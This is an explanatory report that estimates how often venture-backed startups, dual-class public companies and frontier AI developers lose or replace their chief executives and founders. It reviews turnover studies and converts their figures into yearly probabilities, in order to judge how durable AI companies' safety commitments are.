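# How often frontier AI companies lose or change their leaders, and what this means for their safety commitments

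## What counts as a leadership shock and how its base rate is measured

Frontier AI companies are companies, or divisions of companies, that train general-purpose AI models at or near the best available level. Several have published safety commitments, which are promises to limit the risks of their AI by, for example, testing a model before release or pausing development once a model reaches some threshold of ability. Companies have to keep these promises for years for them to be worth much, and whether they do depends a good deal on the people in charge, so it matters how long those people usually stay.

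Founders of fast-growing companies often lose the top job, and AI developers have also had dismissals and boardroom fights. But nobody seems to have published a yearly rate of such events for AI developers as a group. Estimating one requires deciding which events to count, at which companies, and over what period. The choice of events alone can change the estimate by a factor of four.

### Who can dismiss a chief executive

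A startup's founders own all of it at first, and one of them usually serves as chief executive, or founder-CEO. To fund growth, the founders sell shares to investors in stages called rounds, each of which leaves them with a smaller part of the company. Most of these investors are venture capital firms, funds that buy stakes in young companies and hope to sell them later at a large profit. Investors also bargain for seats on the board of directors, the small group with legal charge of the business.

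The board can dismiss the chief executive. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, which governs most large American startups, the directors run the company or oversee those who do, and they normally act by majority vote. Officers such as the chief executive serve for whatever term the bylaws or the board set. Shareholders usually have no direct say. In 2015 a Delaware court struck down a bylaw that would have let shareholders remove officers, as the law firm Hodgson Russ recounts in *Gorman v. Salamone*. Only the company's charter (its certificate of incorporation) can give them that power.

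Shareholders can remove directors, usually without giving a reason. Directors cannot remove each other, a rule that Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation* traces through the Delaware courts. If a board dismisses a founder who holds most of the votes, the founder can therefore remove the directors who voted for the dismissal. But where investors hold a separate class of shares that elects its own director, only that class can remove the director without cause, so a founder with an overall majority may still be stuck with a hostile board.

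Whether a founder is replaced depends largely on who holds the board seats. *Board Dynamics Over the Startup Life Cycle* (Ewens and Malenko, 2025) traces the boards of 7,780 American startups that raised money between 2002 and 2017. At the first financing, founders and other executives held a majority of seats in 47% of companies. By the fourth, venture investors held a majority in 62%. In between, the typical board had two executives, two investors and one independent director, who has the deciding vote when the two sides disagree about replacing the founder. Investors controlled the board after the second round in 60% of startups first financed in 2003, but in only about 25% of those first financed in 2013, so founder replacement rates from the early 2000s may be too high for companies formed since.

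Founders can be forced out even when they control the board and no one can legally dismiss them. *Ousted* (Aran and Pollman, 2023) describes founder-CEOs who had secured strong formal control but resigned under pressure because of poor results, legal trouble, or angry employees. It also points out that startup boards rarely hold contested votes, and that investors often get their way by threatening to withhold the next round of money.

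### Four kinds of event

Four different things can happen to the leadership of a company, and news coverage tends to run them together:

- The chief executive leaves. The exit may be forced (a dismissal, or a resignation under pressure) or voluntary, like a retirement.
- Someone tries to remove the chief executive and fails, or succeeds only briefly, as when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and he returned within days.
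- Co-founders leave, with or without the chief executive.
- Another company absorbs the firm, by buying it or by hiring away most of the people who matter.

A leadership shock is a chief executive's unplanned exit, an attempt to remove the chief executive, or the loss of at least half the founding team within a year. A planned handover does not count, even by a founder. Unplanned exits include those that are not forced, such as when a chief executive dies in office or quits overnight for a rival. A company's absorption into another counts only if it involves one of the three events above. A single crisis counts once, however many dismissals, reinstatements and resignations it contains.

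The threshold for founders is crude. A company with two founders crosses it when one of them leaves, while a company with eleven has to lose six. Still, some threshold is necessary, because a large founding team will occasionally lose a member without much change in the company's leadership.

Why not simply count every departure? The best illustration comes from large public companies. Gentry, Harrison and colleagues (2021), in *A database of CEO turnover and dismissal in S&P 1500 firms, 2000–2018*, sorted 4,141 departures of chief executives by cause:

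| Cause of departure | Number |
|---|---|
| Retirement | 2,193 |
| Dismissal for job performance | 870 |
| Dismissal for personal conduct | 153 |
| New job or venture | 117 |
| Illness | 69 |
| Death | 48 |
| Other, including mergers and interim chiefs | 649 |
| Not enough information | 42 |

Dismissals make up 1,023 of these, about a quarter, so using the overall turnover rate of these public companies as their risk of dismissal would overstate that risk about fourfold. The proportion is different in startups, where the board started 73% of founder-CEO replacements, according to *When Founders are Replaced* (Wasserman, 2012). Multiplying the public companies' turnover rate by that 73% would still overstate their risk of dismissal about threefold.

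Mergers and acquisitions also distort the count. *The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) examined more than 25,000 publicly traded North American companies and found that mergers and acquisitions accounted for 45% of disappearances, against 4.5% for bankruptcy. A merger often ends a chief executive's job without anyone having judged their work. It can also leave the same person running the same laboratory under a new owner, who can overrule that person's safety commitments. This change of control does not appear in a count of departures.

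Even when the categories are clear, outsiders have trouble deciding which one a case belongs in. *What Does CEO Turnover Data Tell Us About Succession Planning?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) notes that boards rarely announce that they fired someone. They give shareholders reasons such as retirement or family instead. When Gentry and colleagues compared their own coding with three earlier datasets, the sources disagreed about what counted as a dismissal 10% to 25% of the time.

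Two cases from Gentry and colleagues show how a forced exit can look voluntary. Donald Peterson stepped down as chief executive of Avaya in July 2006, at 57, as the company reported quarterly income of $44 million, down from $194 million a year earlier. One dataset recorded his exit as voluntary, apparently because he chaired the board for another two months. Ray Irani gave up the top job at Occidental Petroleum in 2011, at 75, after large investors had demanded change. Gentry and colleagues concluded that this was a negotiated ouster, although it looked like a planned retirement, with a named successor, a long handover and a new title of executive chairman. This report counts a forced exit as a shock even if the company uses a long handover to make it look voluntary, so classifying cases like Irani's will always take some judgment.

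Counts of dismissals and attempted removals are probably too low. Gentry and colleagues treated a departure as voluntary unless they found good evidence otherwise, which is sensible but will miss some dismissals. Failed attempts to remove a leader are even harder to detect. If three directors seek a fourth's support and don't get it, the public may never hear of it, so any count of attempted removals is a minimum.

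Medical statistics has a standard remedy for this problem, since doctors often disagree about what a patient died of. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) recommends using an outcome that nobody can misclassify, and regards death from any cause as more robust than death from a particular disease. The equivalent for companies is to record every chief executive's exit first, and only then mark which ones look unplanned or forced. A reader who disagrees about Irani can then reclassify that one case and redo the calculation.

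### Which companies count

The count includes companies and divisions that train general-purpose AI models at or near the best available level. OpenAI and Anthropic qualify as companies, and Google DeepMind qualifies as a division. Chipmakers and firms that build products on other companies' models do not qualify. For a division, its head counts as the chief executive.

Whether a company is included depends only on its models. Adding a company because its boardroom troubles made the news would inflate the rate, since equally capable companies with uneventful boards would be left out. A company that once qualified keeps its years in the count even after it falls behind, is sold or shuts down. Losing a leader may have contributed to its decline, so dropping the company could remove the very events the rate is meant to measure.

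There is no exact cutoff for being "near" the best available level, and the group is so small that including or excluding one borderline company can noticeably change the base rate. It is therefore best to calculate the rate both with and without the borderline companies.

### From a count to a yearly probability

A base rate is how often an event happens in a group of comparable cases, called the reference class. An AI developer can belong to several reference classes, such as venture-backed startups, companies whose founders hold most of the votes, or parts of large public corporations. These classes have different base rates, and there is no formula for choosing the right one. Other AI developers are the closest match, but there are few of them and their history is short. There are thousands of startups to study, but most resemble a frontier AI company only loosely.

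Exposure is measured in company-years, where one company-year is one company observed for one year. Suppose three companies have existed for four, six and ten years, a total of 20 company-years, and two of them had their first leadership shock at the very end of those periods. The hazard rate is then 2/20, or 0.10 per year. A hazard rate is the rate at which an event happens to companies that have not yet had it, so strictly speaking a company stops adding exposure after its first shock. Repeat shocks can also be counted, but then the company has to stay under observation after its first shock, and the result is an average event rate.

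The third company in that example had no shock during the observation period, so we know only that its time to a first shock is longer than that period. Statisticians call this censoring, and Clark and colleagues identify it as the main reason that survival data need their own methods. Leaving such companies out because they have no event to report makes the rate too high, since every company still in the count has had a shock.

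Leaving out surviving companies overstates how often companies disappear. When Daepp and colleagues looked only at companies that both appeared and disappeared between 1950 and 2009, the hazard of disappearing was about 0.098 a year. When they included the survivors, by dividing all disappearances by the total years all companies had lived, it fell to 0.058. This raised the estimated time for half of a group to disappear from seven years to twelve.

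Published studies often give neither events nor company-years. They give a cumulative share, such as the proportion of founders replaced within some number of years. If the hazard rate *h* is constant, the share of companies that still have not had the event after *T* years is exp(−*hT*). Call the share that has had it *p*. Then 1 − *p* = exp(−*hT*), and solving for *h* gives

*h* = −ln(1 − *p*) / *T*

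The probability of the event within any one year, for a company that has so far escaped it, is

1 − exp(−*h*)

If 40% of the companies in a group have had the event after six years, the share that has not is 0.6. The natural logarithm of 0.6 is about −0.511, and dividing 0.511 by six gives a hazard of about 0.085. The yearly probability is 1 − exp(−0.085), or about 8%.

Dividing 40% by six gives 6.7% a year, which is too low because the group at risk keeps shrinking. Of 100 companies, about eight have the event in the first year, which leaves 92 at risk in the second, and only about 65 remain by the sixth. At the same hazard of 0.085 a year, the chance of at least one event is about 35% over five years and 57% over ten. The ten-year figure is more useful for assessing a promise that is supposed to last a decade.

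The formula needs a value for *T*, which some well-known figures lack. *Do Founders Control Start-up Firms that Go Public?* (Broughman and Fried, 2020) found that 60% of founders were no longer chief executive by the time their company went public. Converting that figure to a yearly rate would require knowing how long each company took to go public. The figure also covers only companies successful enough to go public.

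### What a constant rate leaves out

The conversion assumes that the risk is the same every year. This is roughly true for the disappearance of whole companies. Daepp and colleagues found that the hazard hardly depends on a company's age, apart from a lower risk in the first few years. There is good reason to doubt the assumption for founders. Wasserman (2003), in *Founder-CEO Succession and the Paradox of Entrepreneurial Success*, followed 202 internet startups and found that the rate of succession depended on two milestones, finishing the product and raising each round of outside money, so the risk clusters around those events.

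This matters for anyone asking about a particular year. Suppose the 40% in the example had all fallen in two of the six years, when the companies were raising money. The risk would be about 23% in each of those two years and zero in the other four. The constant-rate answer of 8% would be right as an average, but too low for the two fundraising years and too high for the rest.

Differences between companies cause a subtler problem. Suppose half the companies in the group were perfectly stable and the other half fragile, so that all of the 40% came from the fragile half. The yearly risk across the group would start at about 12%. Six years later, most of the fragile companies would have had their shock, and the risk among companies still without one would be about 4%, even though no company had become safer. A long record without a shock can therefore be evidence that a company is stable, and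 a single constant rate ignores that evidence.

The standard methods for censored data also assume, as Clark and colleagues explain, that cases that drop out of view are as likely to have the event later as cases that stay. Absorption by another company probably violates this assumption. A firm that is short of money or has a divided leadership has more reason to sell, and after the sale, the shock it was heading for may never happen in a form anyone can count. Treating such a sale as an ordinary end of observation would make the estimated hazard too low.

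## How often venture-backed startups replace their founders

Published figures for the share of venture-backed startups that replace their founders range from about 15% to about 60%. The studies cover overlapping groups of American companies over much the same years, so most of the gap comes from what the researchers counted. For companies that lasted long enough to raise several funding rounds, the yearly figures mostly fall between 11% and 15%.

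### What the main studies counted

In a 2012 talk, Wasserman reported that the share of founders who were still chief executive fell to half a little after their company's fourth year. Among companies that had raised a third round of financing, 52% of founders had lost the job.

Broughman and Fried began with 18,809 American startups that received their first venture money between 1990 and 2012 and raised at least $5 million in total. By the end of 2012, 1,961 of these had held an initial public offering (IPO), the sale that first puts a company's shares on the stock market. Broughman and Fried drew 700 of them at random, found usable filings for 652, and read the chief executive's biography in each prospectus. A founder was chief executive at 269 of the 652 companies, or 41%. The other 59% had a chief executive who was not a founder, and this figure is usually rounded to 60%.

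According to later filings, 209 of the 269 founders were still running a public company one year after the IPO, and only 138 after three years. Some of the other 131 lost the position because their company left the stock market, for instance through a takeover or bankruptcy. Among the 197 companies that were still public after three years, 59 founders (30%) had given up or lost the job. At the IPO, 46 founder-CEOs held at least 30% of the votes together with their co-founders, but three years later only 16 still had both the job and that many votes.

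Chahine and Zhang also studied companies that went public, but they counted changes of chief executive, including from one hired manager to another. Their sample was 1,156 venture-backed American IPOs between 1995 and 2013. According to Rice Business' *When Are Venture Capitalists Likely To Replace a CEO?*, 472 of these companies (40.8%) changed chief executive between the first venture round and the IPO.

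*Founder Replacement and Startup Performance* (Ewens and Marx, 2018) reports the lowest figure and includes startups that never went public. Of 11,929 companies founded between 1995 and 2008, 15% had replaced at least one founder. The study counted founders in any executive role, so the 15% includes a company that replaced its founding head of engineering but kept its founder-CEO.

In a 2002 study of roughly 170 young Silicon Valley companies, Hellmann and Puri found that companies with venture funding were more likely to replace a founder with an outsider, and did so sooner. According to the *Internet Appendix of "Founder Replacement and Startup Performance"*, about 40% of the replaced founders in Hellmann and Puri's data stayed on in another role, as did 38% of those in Ewens and Marx's. A founder may therefore still work at the company but no longer have the power to keep promises made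 as chief executive.

Co-founder departures are a separate matter, and the newest figures on them come from Carta, which manages startups' share records. *Cofounder Breakup Rates May Be Slightly Declining* (Walker, 2026) examined 18,920 American startups that began with two founders and had raised some outside money. Of those founded in 2017, 25.6% had lost a co-founder by the fourth year, and each of these cases would count as a leadership shock.

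### Why the figures are so far apart

Part of the gap comes from different denominators. The companies in Ewens and Marx's data had about 25,600 founders, an average of 2.15 each, and the appendix lists 1,999 replacements, or 8% of founders. But most founders are not chief executives. *Executive Turnover in Venture-backed Entrepreneurial Firms* (Ewens and Marx, 2013), an unfinished earlier draft, found that companies replaced their chief executives more often than their other senior managers.

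Many startups also fail too early to replace anyone. More than half of the companies in the 2013 draft failed within four years, and Ewens and Marx suspect that many shut down when they might otherwise have changed managers. Companies that reached an IPO did so an average of 4.2 years after their first venture round.

The studies also differ in the quality of their records. Ewens and Marx started from a commercial database that lacked the date on which an executive joined or left in about 70% of cases. They filled many of the gaps from online résumés and company websites, but in the 2013 draft they could count a replacement only if they could date it. The 15% figure is therefore probably too low, by an unknown amount. Broughman and Fried had a prospectus for every company in their final sample, and companies must name their chief executive in a prospectus.

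In the 2013 draft, the average turnover rate across all executives was 7.7% in companies that went public and 12% in the full sample. This suggests that a sample of IPOs would understate how often startups replace their leaders.

Even the two IPO studies differ. Broughman and Fried found that 59% of companies had no founder as chief executive at IPO, while Chahine and Zhang found that 40.8% had changed chief executive. Chahine and Zhang counted changes only from the first venture round, so they missed any founder who had already stepped aside. If the two samples are comparable, someone other than a founder must have been running at least 18% of the companies before venture investors arrived. Broughman and Fried may also have had an unusual sample or a stricter definition of a founder, since they cite four earlier studies in which 51% to 60% of venture-backed companies still had a founder-CEO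 at IPO, compared with 41% in their own.

None of these shares separates forced exits from voluntary ones. The only figure that does is Wasserman's finding that boards initiated 73% of replacements. This may undercount forced exits, because a founder who volunteers to leave may have guessed that the board was about to replace them.

### Yearly rates

The table converts these shares to yearly probabilities, assuming the risk is the same every year. Only some of the studies give a duration, so each row lists the assumed duration.

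| Group | Event | Share | Assumed duration | Yearly probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserman: startups by age | Founder no longer chief executive | 50% | 4.25 years from founding | 15% |
| Broughman and Fried: companies at IPO | Founder not chief executive | 59% | 4.2 years from first venture round, their average | 19% |
| Chahine and Zhang: companies at IPO | Any change of chief executive | 40.8% | 4.2 years, borrowed from Broughman and Fried | 12% |
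| Broughman and Fried: companies still public three years after IPO | Founder-CEO gone from the job | 30% | 3 years | 11% |
| Ewens and Marx: all venture-backed startups | At least one founder replaced | 15% | 4 years, roughly the companies' average age | 4% |
| Walker: two-founder startups from 2017 | A co-founder left | 25.6% | 4 years | 7% |

The 19% figure is the least reliable in the table because it treats every founder who left as having done so after the first venture round, even those who left earlier. Counting from founding instead, and assuming two years between founding and that round, would lower it to 13%. Applying the same 4.2 years to the four earlier IPO studies gives figures between 11% and 15%.

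The time companies took to go public also suggests that the risk was not a steady 19% a year. Of the companies that took longer than the median 3.7 years, 36.8% had a founder-CEO, compared with 45.4% of the quicker ones. A constant risk that high would have produced a much wider gap. Many of these founders probably lost the job early on, or never had it.

Broughman and Fried's three-year check is also slightly imprecise. They used the first annual shareholder filing made at least 36 months after the IPO, which could come as late as 48 months. Using 3.5 years instead of three lowers the 11% to 10%.

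In their 2013 draft, Ewens and Marx also counted how many chief executives companies replaced in each calendar year, and found a rate of 4% to 5%. This agrees with the 4% figure but gives it only limited support, because both numbers come from the same incomplete database.

For a company that has raised several rounds of funding, an annual replacement rate of 11% to 15% is a better guide than 4%. At 12% a year, half of founder-CEOs would be replaced within about five and a half years. If boards initiate 73% of replacements, then at Wasserman's 15% rate they push out about 11% of founder-CEOs each year.

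### What triggers a replacement

In the largest dataset, bad news is the strongest trigger of executive turnover. Private companies have no share price, so Ewens and Marx measured trouble by the timing of fundraising. They classed a startup as "living dead" if its next round came later than for 90% of companies in the same industry and at the same stage. Executives at these startups were 60% more likely to lose their jobs. Good news, such as a first profit or a jump in staff numbers, also raised turnover, but by far less.

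This seems to conflict with Wasserman's finding that founders lose the job after finishing a product or raising money. *New Firm Performance and the Replacement of Founder‐CEOs* (Thompson and Chen, 2015), a study of 4,172 Danish startups, offers a way to reconcile the two. It argues that boards replace founders whose ability does not match the quality of the business. They may replace a weak founder whose company is failing, or a good founder whose company is growing fast but who has never managed 500 people. The model predicts more replacements among both the worst and the best performers, and the Danish data support this.

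Wasserman also pointed out in the talk that founders are least ready to hear that they should step down when they have just shipped the product and won over new investors. When a founder is replaced, the rest of the team must decide whether to stay.

New investors affect who runs a startup, apart from the money they bring. Conti and Graham, in *Prominent Investor Influence on Startup CEO Replacement and Performance*, compared closely matched startups and found that companies were more likely to replace their chief executive when prominent investors took part. The effect was larger in young companies and in those with weak governance. The successors were mostly outsiders who had run a startup before. *Prominent Investors Do Startups a Favor by Booting Their CEOs* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2016) defines prominent investors as those with long experience, a strong reputation and close ties within the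 industry. Such investors presumably know more potential successors.

Broughman and Fried's data are weak evidence of the same pattern. Founders ran 36% of the companies backed by at least one of ten top-ranked venture firms and 43% of the rest, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Chahine and Zhang also found that distant investors, who could not easily monitor a startup, were quicker to change its leadership, particularly if the chief executive lacked experience. Chief executives who had already led another company through an IPO were much less likely to be replaced.

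Turnover also depends on market conditions, which founders don't control. In the 2013 draft, turnover rose by about 13% when the number of recent IPOs and acquisitions in an industry was one standard deviation above average. It also rose when investors were investing heavily in the industry. Boards may be looking for someone to lead a sale or an IPO while prices are high, or executives may be getting better offers elsewhere. The draft's evidence can't distinguish between these explanations. The difference matters for AI developers because a chief executive who leaves for a rival has not been forced out.

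### Does replacing a founder help the company?

Startups that replace a founder do worse on average. In one appendix regression covering 8,879 startups, they were about 6 percentage points less likely to reach an IPO or an attractive acquisition. But boards often replace founders because the company is already in trouble, so this comparison cannot show that the replacement did harm.

Ewens and Marx looked for something that would change the chance of a replacement without changing the startup's prospects. They chose non-compete agreements, which stop employees from leaving to work for a competitor and so make experienced executives harder to hire. Between 1995 and 2016, 14 American states made these agreements easier or harder to enforce, at different times.

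When a state tightens enforcement, startups there have fewer outside executives to choose from, so some boards keep a founder they would otherwise have replaced. Loosening enforcement has the opposite effect. Startups in other states serve as the comparison group. If the law affects startups only through the supply of possible successors, any difference in later success between the two groups must come from whether boards replaced their founders. Economists call an outside influence used this way an instrument.

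The estimated effect changed from negative to positive when Ewens and Marx used the instrument. They found that replacing a founder raised the chance of an IPO or a good acquisition. The benefit was larger when the founder held one of the top executive posts, and apparently also when the founder left the company.

The size of the benefit is very uncertain. In one of the appendix's robustness checks, replacement raises the chance of success by 42 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 11 to 73. Another check, which compares startups within the same investor's portfolio, gives 90 points, with an interval that extends far above the maximum possible increase of 100. The law changes also predict replacements only weakly in that check, and weak instruments give unreliable estimates. It is reasonable to accept that replacement helps but to disregard the estimates of how much.

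The assumption that the laws work only through successors is also open to doubt, because non-compete agreements bind engineers and salespeople too. A startup may do better because it can hire them more easily, or worse because they can leave for a rival. The appendix reports no significant link between the law changes and the number of startup IPOs and acquisitions in each state. But for the states that changed their laws, the estimate is compatible with anything from a fall of over a third to a rise of about 13%.

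Even if the result is right, it applies only to founders whose jobs depended on whether a good successor was available. It doesn't cover founders whose boards would have replaced them whatever the law, probably including most of those who leave in a sudden crisis. Success is also defined from an investor's point of view, so a sale at a high price counts as a good outcome even if the new owner drops every promise the founder made.

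A founder's early death is closer to an unplanned exit, since nobody chooses the timing or has a successor waiting. *Founding Teams and Startup Performance* (Choi, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2021) found that such deaths do lasting damage to startups' size, productivity and chances of survival. A 2026 Census Bureau working paper, *The Evolving Impact of Founders on Startup Employee Retention*, found that other employees also become more likely to leave, with larger effects in older and bigger startups. These findings don't contradict Ewens and Marx, because replacing a founder with a carefully chosen executive is different from losing one suddenly. An unplanned exit at an AI developer could resemble either, depending on whether the board has a successor ready.

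A company may not need a new leader to change course. Knowledge at Wharton describes research that found no evidence that people other than founders had a meaningful effect on strategic change in startups. Founders could either push for change or resist it. Tim Westergren of the music service Pandora, for example, refused for years to alter its business model.

In Denmark the outcomes were mixed. Companies that replaced the founder were much more likely to fail, but those that survived grew considerably faster.

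### Whether today's founders are safer

The old replacement rates may no longer apply, because most of these companies took their first venture money before 2010 and founders have since gained bargaining power. Some leading venture firms, including Andreessen Horowitz, openly prefer founders to stay in charge.

AI founders look especially well placed to keep control of their companies. Carta's *Founder Ownership Report 2026* (2026) covers financing rounds from 2021 to 2025. At Series B, usually the second large venture round, the median AI founding team still owned 27.3% of its company, compared with 21.8% for other teams. But even in this period, founders' stakes shrank quickly. Across all sectors, the median founding team owned 56% after the seed round, a small early round, and 16.1% by Series C, slightly less than the portion set aside for employees.

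In Broughman and Fried's sample, the share of companies going public with a founder-CEO fell from 44% of the 486 companies first financed in the 1990s to 32% of the 166 first financed from 2000 to 2012. That share should have risen if friendlier financing kept founders in the job.

One explanation is that venture firms in the late 1990s rushed young companies onto the stock market to show off their successes, which left less time to replace founders. That can't be the whole explanation, because the sampled companies first financed between 2005 and 2009 went public after only 2.5 years on average, yet just 33% had a founder-CEO. However, this group included only 46 companies.

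Around 20% of companies had a founder as CEO three years after their IPO, whatever year they went public. Companies that went public in the boom years were more likely to have a founder as CEO at the IPO, but those founders then lost the job faster.

These figures cover only companies that went public by 2012, so founders may have been replaced less often since then. More recent data on co-founder departures show little sign of that. In *Cofounder Departure Rates by Year After Founding*, Walker (2025) found that 17.1% of founders who started in early 2017 had left within three years, compared with nearly a quarter of those who started in late 2021. By March 2026, Walker saw departures falling slightly in the newest companies after a peak in 2020–2022. Those companies are still young, and the peak may have had more to do with the funding boom and subsequent slump than with how investors treat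 founders.

These numbers depend on which startups are in the sample. *Cofounder Breakups Are Becoming Slightly More Common* (Walker, 2025) reported that 20.3% of companies founded in 2017 had lost a founder by the fourth year, while the later analysis reported 25.6%. The earlier sample included three-founder teams, and Walker gave its size as a number of founders, not companies. Carta's counts are probably too low, because a company sometimes shuts down over a quarrel between founders before anyone formally leaves.

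How much money a company raises may matter more than when it was founded. *The Throne vs. the Kingdom* (Wasserman 2016) studied 6,130 American startups and found that those whose founders still controlled the board or held the top job were significantly less valuable. Wasserman argues that founders have to give up control to attract the money and people a valuable company needs. Broughman and Fried found a similar but weaker pattern: founders ran 38% of the companies that had raised more than the median amount before their IPO, and 45% of those that had raised less.

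Frontier AI companies need far more capital than either group, which ought to put their founders at greater risk, but the very largest companies in Broughman and Fried's sample don't fit that pattern. Of the 27 worth more than $1.5 billion at their IPO, 14 (52%) still had a founder as chief executive, though the largest, Google, did not.

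## How often chief executives leave when founders hold control or the company is public

Founders who fear losing the top job can bargain for shares or board seats meant to prevent their removal. These arrangements protect founders less than critics feared. Aran, Broughman and Pollman found in *CEO Turnover at Dual-Class Firms* (2025) that chief executives of venture-backed companies left at a rate of about 10% a year after the IPO if insiders held extra votes, and about 14% if they did not. Takeovers accounted for nearly all of the difference.

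### How extra votes are supposed to protect a founder

In a company with dual-class stock, the public buys shares with one vote each, while founders and other insiders hold shares that typically carry ten.

Suppose a founder owns 15 million shares with ten votes each, and the public owns the company's other 85 million shares, with one vote each. The founder has 150 million of the 235 million votes, or 64%, while owning 15% of the company. If nobody else holds ten-vote shares, a founder needs about 9.1% of the company for a majority of the votes. Peloton and Pinterest gave their insiders 20 votes a share, which lowers the threshold to 4.8%.

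A founder with a majority of shareholder votes can replace a hostile board. Founders of private companies can get similar protection by contract. Travis Kalanick of Uber, for example, had the right to fill three extra board seats.

But founders rarely hold all the ten-vote shares. If venture firms own 25 million of them and the public owns 60 million ordinary shares, the same founder has only 33% of the votes and the venture firms have 54%. The founder's share of the vote rises again as those investors sell, because high-vote shares normally become ordinary shares when sold to the public. Aran and Pollman describe this happening at Pinterest, where Ben Silbermann and another co-founder together had 13.4% of the votes at the 2019 IPO, and Silbermann alone later had 37%.

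About 3% of companies that went public in 2004, the year of Google's IPO, had dual-class shares. In 2017–2019, 19% of companies that went public had founders who controlled them through such shares.

### Why founders with the votes still resign

Founders with enough votes to stop the board from firing them can still decide that staying isn't worth it. *Ousted*, by Aran and Pollman, describes several kinds of pressure that lead founders to that decision.

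The most common pressure on founders who hold voting control is financial. John Foley, founder-CEO of the exercise-bike company Peloton, had nearly 40% of the votes and his co-founders had another 18%, enough to outvote everyone else. But he had also pledged about a fifth of his stake, worth over $300 million a year earlier, as security for personal loans. When the share price collapsed, Goldman Sachs asked him for more collateral. Blackwells Capital, an investment fund, then campaigned to get him out. It couldn't outvote him, so it tried to persuade him with slides quoting his own doubts about his ability as a manager. Foley resigned as chief executive in February 2022 and as chair that September. He has denied that the loans were the main reason.

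At private companies, chief executives face more pressure to leave when the cash runs out. Adam Neumann held a majority of the votes at WeWork, an office-rental company that had to abandon its IPO in 2019 and find money elsewhere. Its largest investor, SoftBank, offered a rescue that required Neumann to leave. SoftBank agreed to buy most of his shares and lent him $500 million to repay his personal bank debts. WeWork is probably the case in *Ousted* most like a frontier AI company, which also spends heavily and needs continued funding from outside investors.

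Legal trouble can have the same effect. Parker Conrad controlled three of the four board seats at Zenefits, which sold software for managing staff and their health insurance. He resigned in February 2016 after admitting he had written a program that let employees get around state licensing rules for insurance brokers. Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in the company, pushed for his resignation despite its preference for keeping founders in charge. According to press reports that Aran and Pollman cite, Conrad used his board seats to negotiate better exit terms, including a severance payment.

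Employees and the public can also turn against a founder. At Pinterest, complaints of racism and sexism led to lawsuits and a "digital walkout" by staff. Silbermann resigned as chief executive in June 2022, although he and a co-founder who had left the company together held about 70% of the votes. Pinterest's share price had also fallen by 76%, so the case doesn't show that employees' anger alone would have led him to resign.

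Founders also leave for personal reasons. Larry Page and Sergey Brin gave up their executive roles at Google's parent company, Alphabet, in December 2019, saying that they did not believe in keeping such roles once there was a better alternative. This looks more like a planned handover than an ouster.

Aran and Pollman concede that some founders keep their jobs despite the pressure. Mark Zuckerberg stayed in charge of Meta through a privacy scandal and a fall of more than 50% in its share price. They think Meta's large cash reserves helped, since investors have little leverage over a company that doesn't need new money. Other founders leave too late to save the company. One was Elizabeth Holmes, who had 100 votes a share at Theranos, the blood-testing company that collapsed amid fraud allegations.

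Some founders who lose the chief executive job keep much of their power, and a few get the job back. Kalanick resigned as Uber's chief executive in June 2017 but stayed on the board until December 2019. It took a lawsuit by one investor and a share sale to another to reduce his control. Steve Jobs returned to run Apple years after losing his position, and the company then had its greatest success.

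*Ousted* shows that voting control does not fully protect founders. It can't show how often that protection fails, because it covers selected cases in which founders left, and calculating a rate also requires counting those who stayed. Aran and Pollman acknowledge that the frequency is hard to measure.

### How long chief executives last at dual-class companies

Aran and colleagues started with 1,009 American venture-backed companies that went public between 2002 and 2020, and found 79 whose insiders held high-vote shares. They matched each of these with two single-class companies of similar size, industry and IPO date. By July 2025, 162 of the 237 people who had been chief executive at the IPO had left. The other 75 were censored cases, meaning that no departure had been observed, so the researchers used survival analysis.

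| Measure | Dual-class | Single-class |
|---|---|---|
| Median time from IPO to exit | 5.6 years | 4.4 years |
| Yearly probability implied by the median | 11.6% | 14.6% |
| Exits per year at risk, counted directly | 10.1% | 13.8% |
| The same, without takeovers and bankruptcies | 7.0% | 7.6% |
| The same, only exits where news reports or press releases cited poor performance | 2.3% | 2.4% |

The second row uses the same constant-rate formula as before. The direct counts are somewhat lower, partly because they leave out a few exits due to death or illness. Most of the difference probably arises because the risk of a chief executive leaving is not spread evenly over the years after an IPO.

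In a January 2025 summary, Aran and colleagues reported medians of 6.6 years for the dual-class group and 4.3 years for the other group. The dual-class group had 79 companies both times, so its median probably fell by a year because of later exits or corrected records. With the earlier median, the yearly probability of departure would be 10.0%.

Takeovers explain most of the difference between the two groups. Another company had bought 31% of the single-class companies by July 2025, but only 15% of the dual-class ones. A founder has a good reason to resist a sale because it ends both the job and the extra votes, while a founder who only steps down as chief executive can keep the shares. Extra votes might therefore also protect safety commitments from a new owner. But the comparison doesn't prove that extra votes prevent takeovers, because companies that hope to be bought may be less likely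 to issue shares that carry them.

This data also leaves open the possibility that voting control helps chief executives keep their jobs. Only 11 of the 79 dual-class chief executives held a majority of the votes after the IPO. The median share was 18%, and venture investors together usually held more. Most of these chief executives could therefore have been removed, and 11 cases are too few to show how much a majority protects someone.

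In the newer analysis, chief executives with more votes left slightly less often, but the difference was small enough to be chance. In the January summary, Aran and colleagues reported that chief executives with less than 5% of the votes left at a rate of 21.4% a year, compared with 9.2% for everyone else. Above 10%, having more votes seemed to make little difference. Founders who expect trouble may bargain for more votes, which would make votes look less protective than they are.

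Chief executive turnover was higher at companies where venture investors held more of the votes. The reason is unclear, because Aran and colleagues found no sign that these investors reacted more strongly to poor results.

When a frontier AI company is a division of a larger one, a founder's control of the parent company doesn't protect the division's leader. Zuckerberg's votes protect his own position at Meta, but he can replace whoever runs its AI research.

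Some dual-class companies set a date, known as a sunset, on which the extra votes expire. Sunsets had little chance to affect the results, because they were due an average of 9.6 years after the IPO and only seven of the 37 companies that had one reached it with the same chief executive. Another 21 replaced their chief executive at least 2.6 years before the sunset.

Of the 31 chief executives of dual-class companies who resigned, were replaced or fell ill, 21 took another role at the company, including 16 who became chair of the board. Four eventually returned as chief executive. Eighteen of the 31 held more than a quarter of the votes when they stepped down, so they may still have had a say in whether the company kept any promises they had made.

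### How many of the exits were forced

There is no reliable count of forced exits at these companies. Excluding takeovers, bankruptcies, illness and death, news reports or press releases cited poor performance in 10 of the 30 dual-class exits and 20 of the 62 single-class exits, about a third in each group. The true share is probably higher, since companies often hide the reason.

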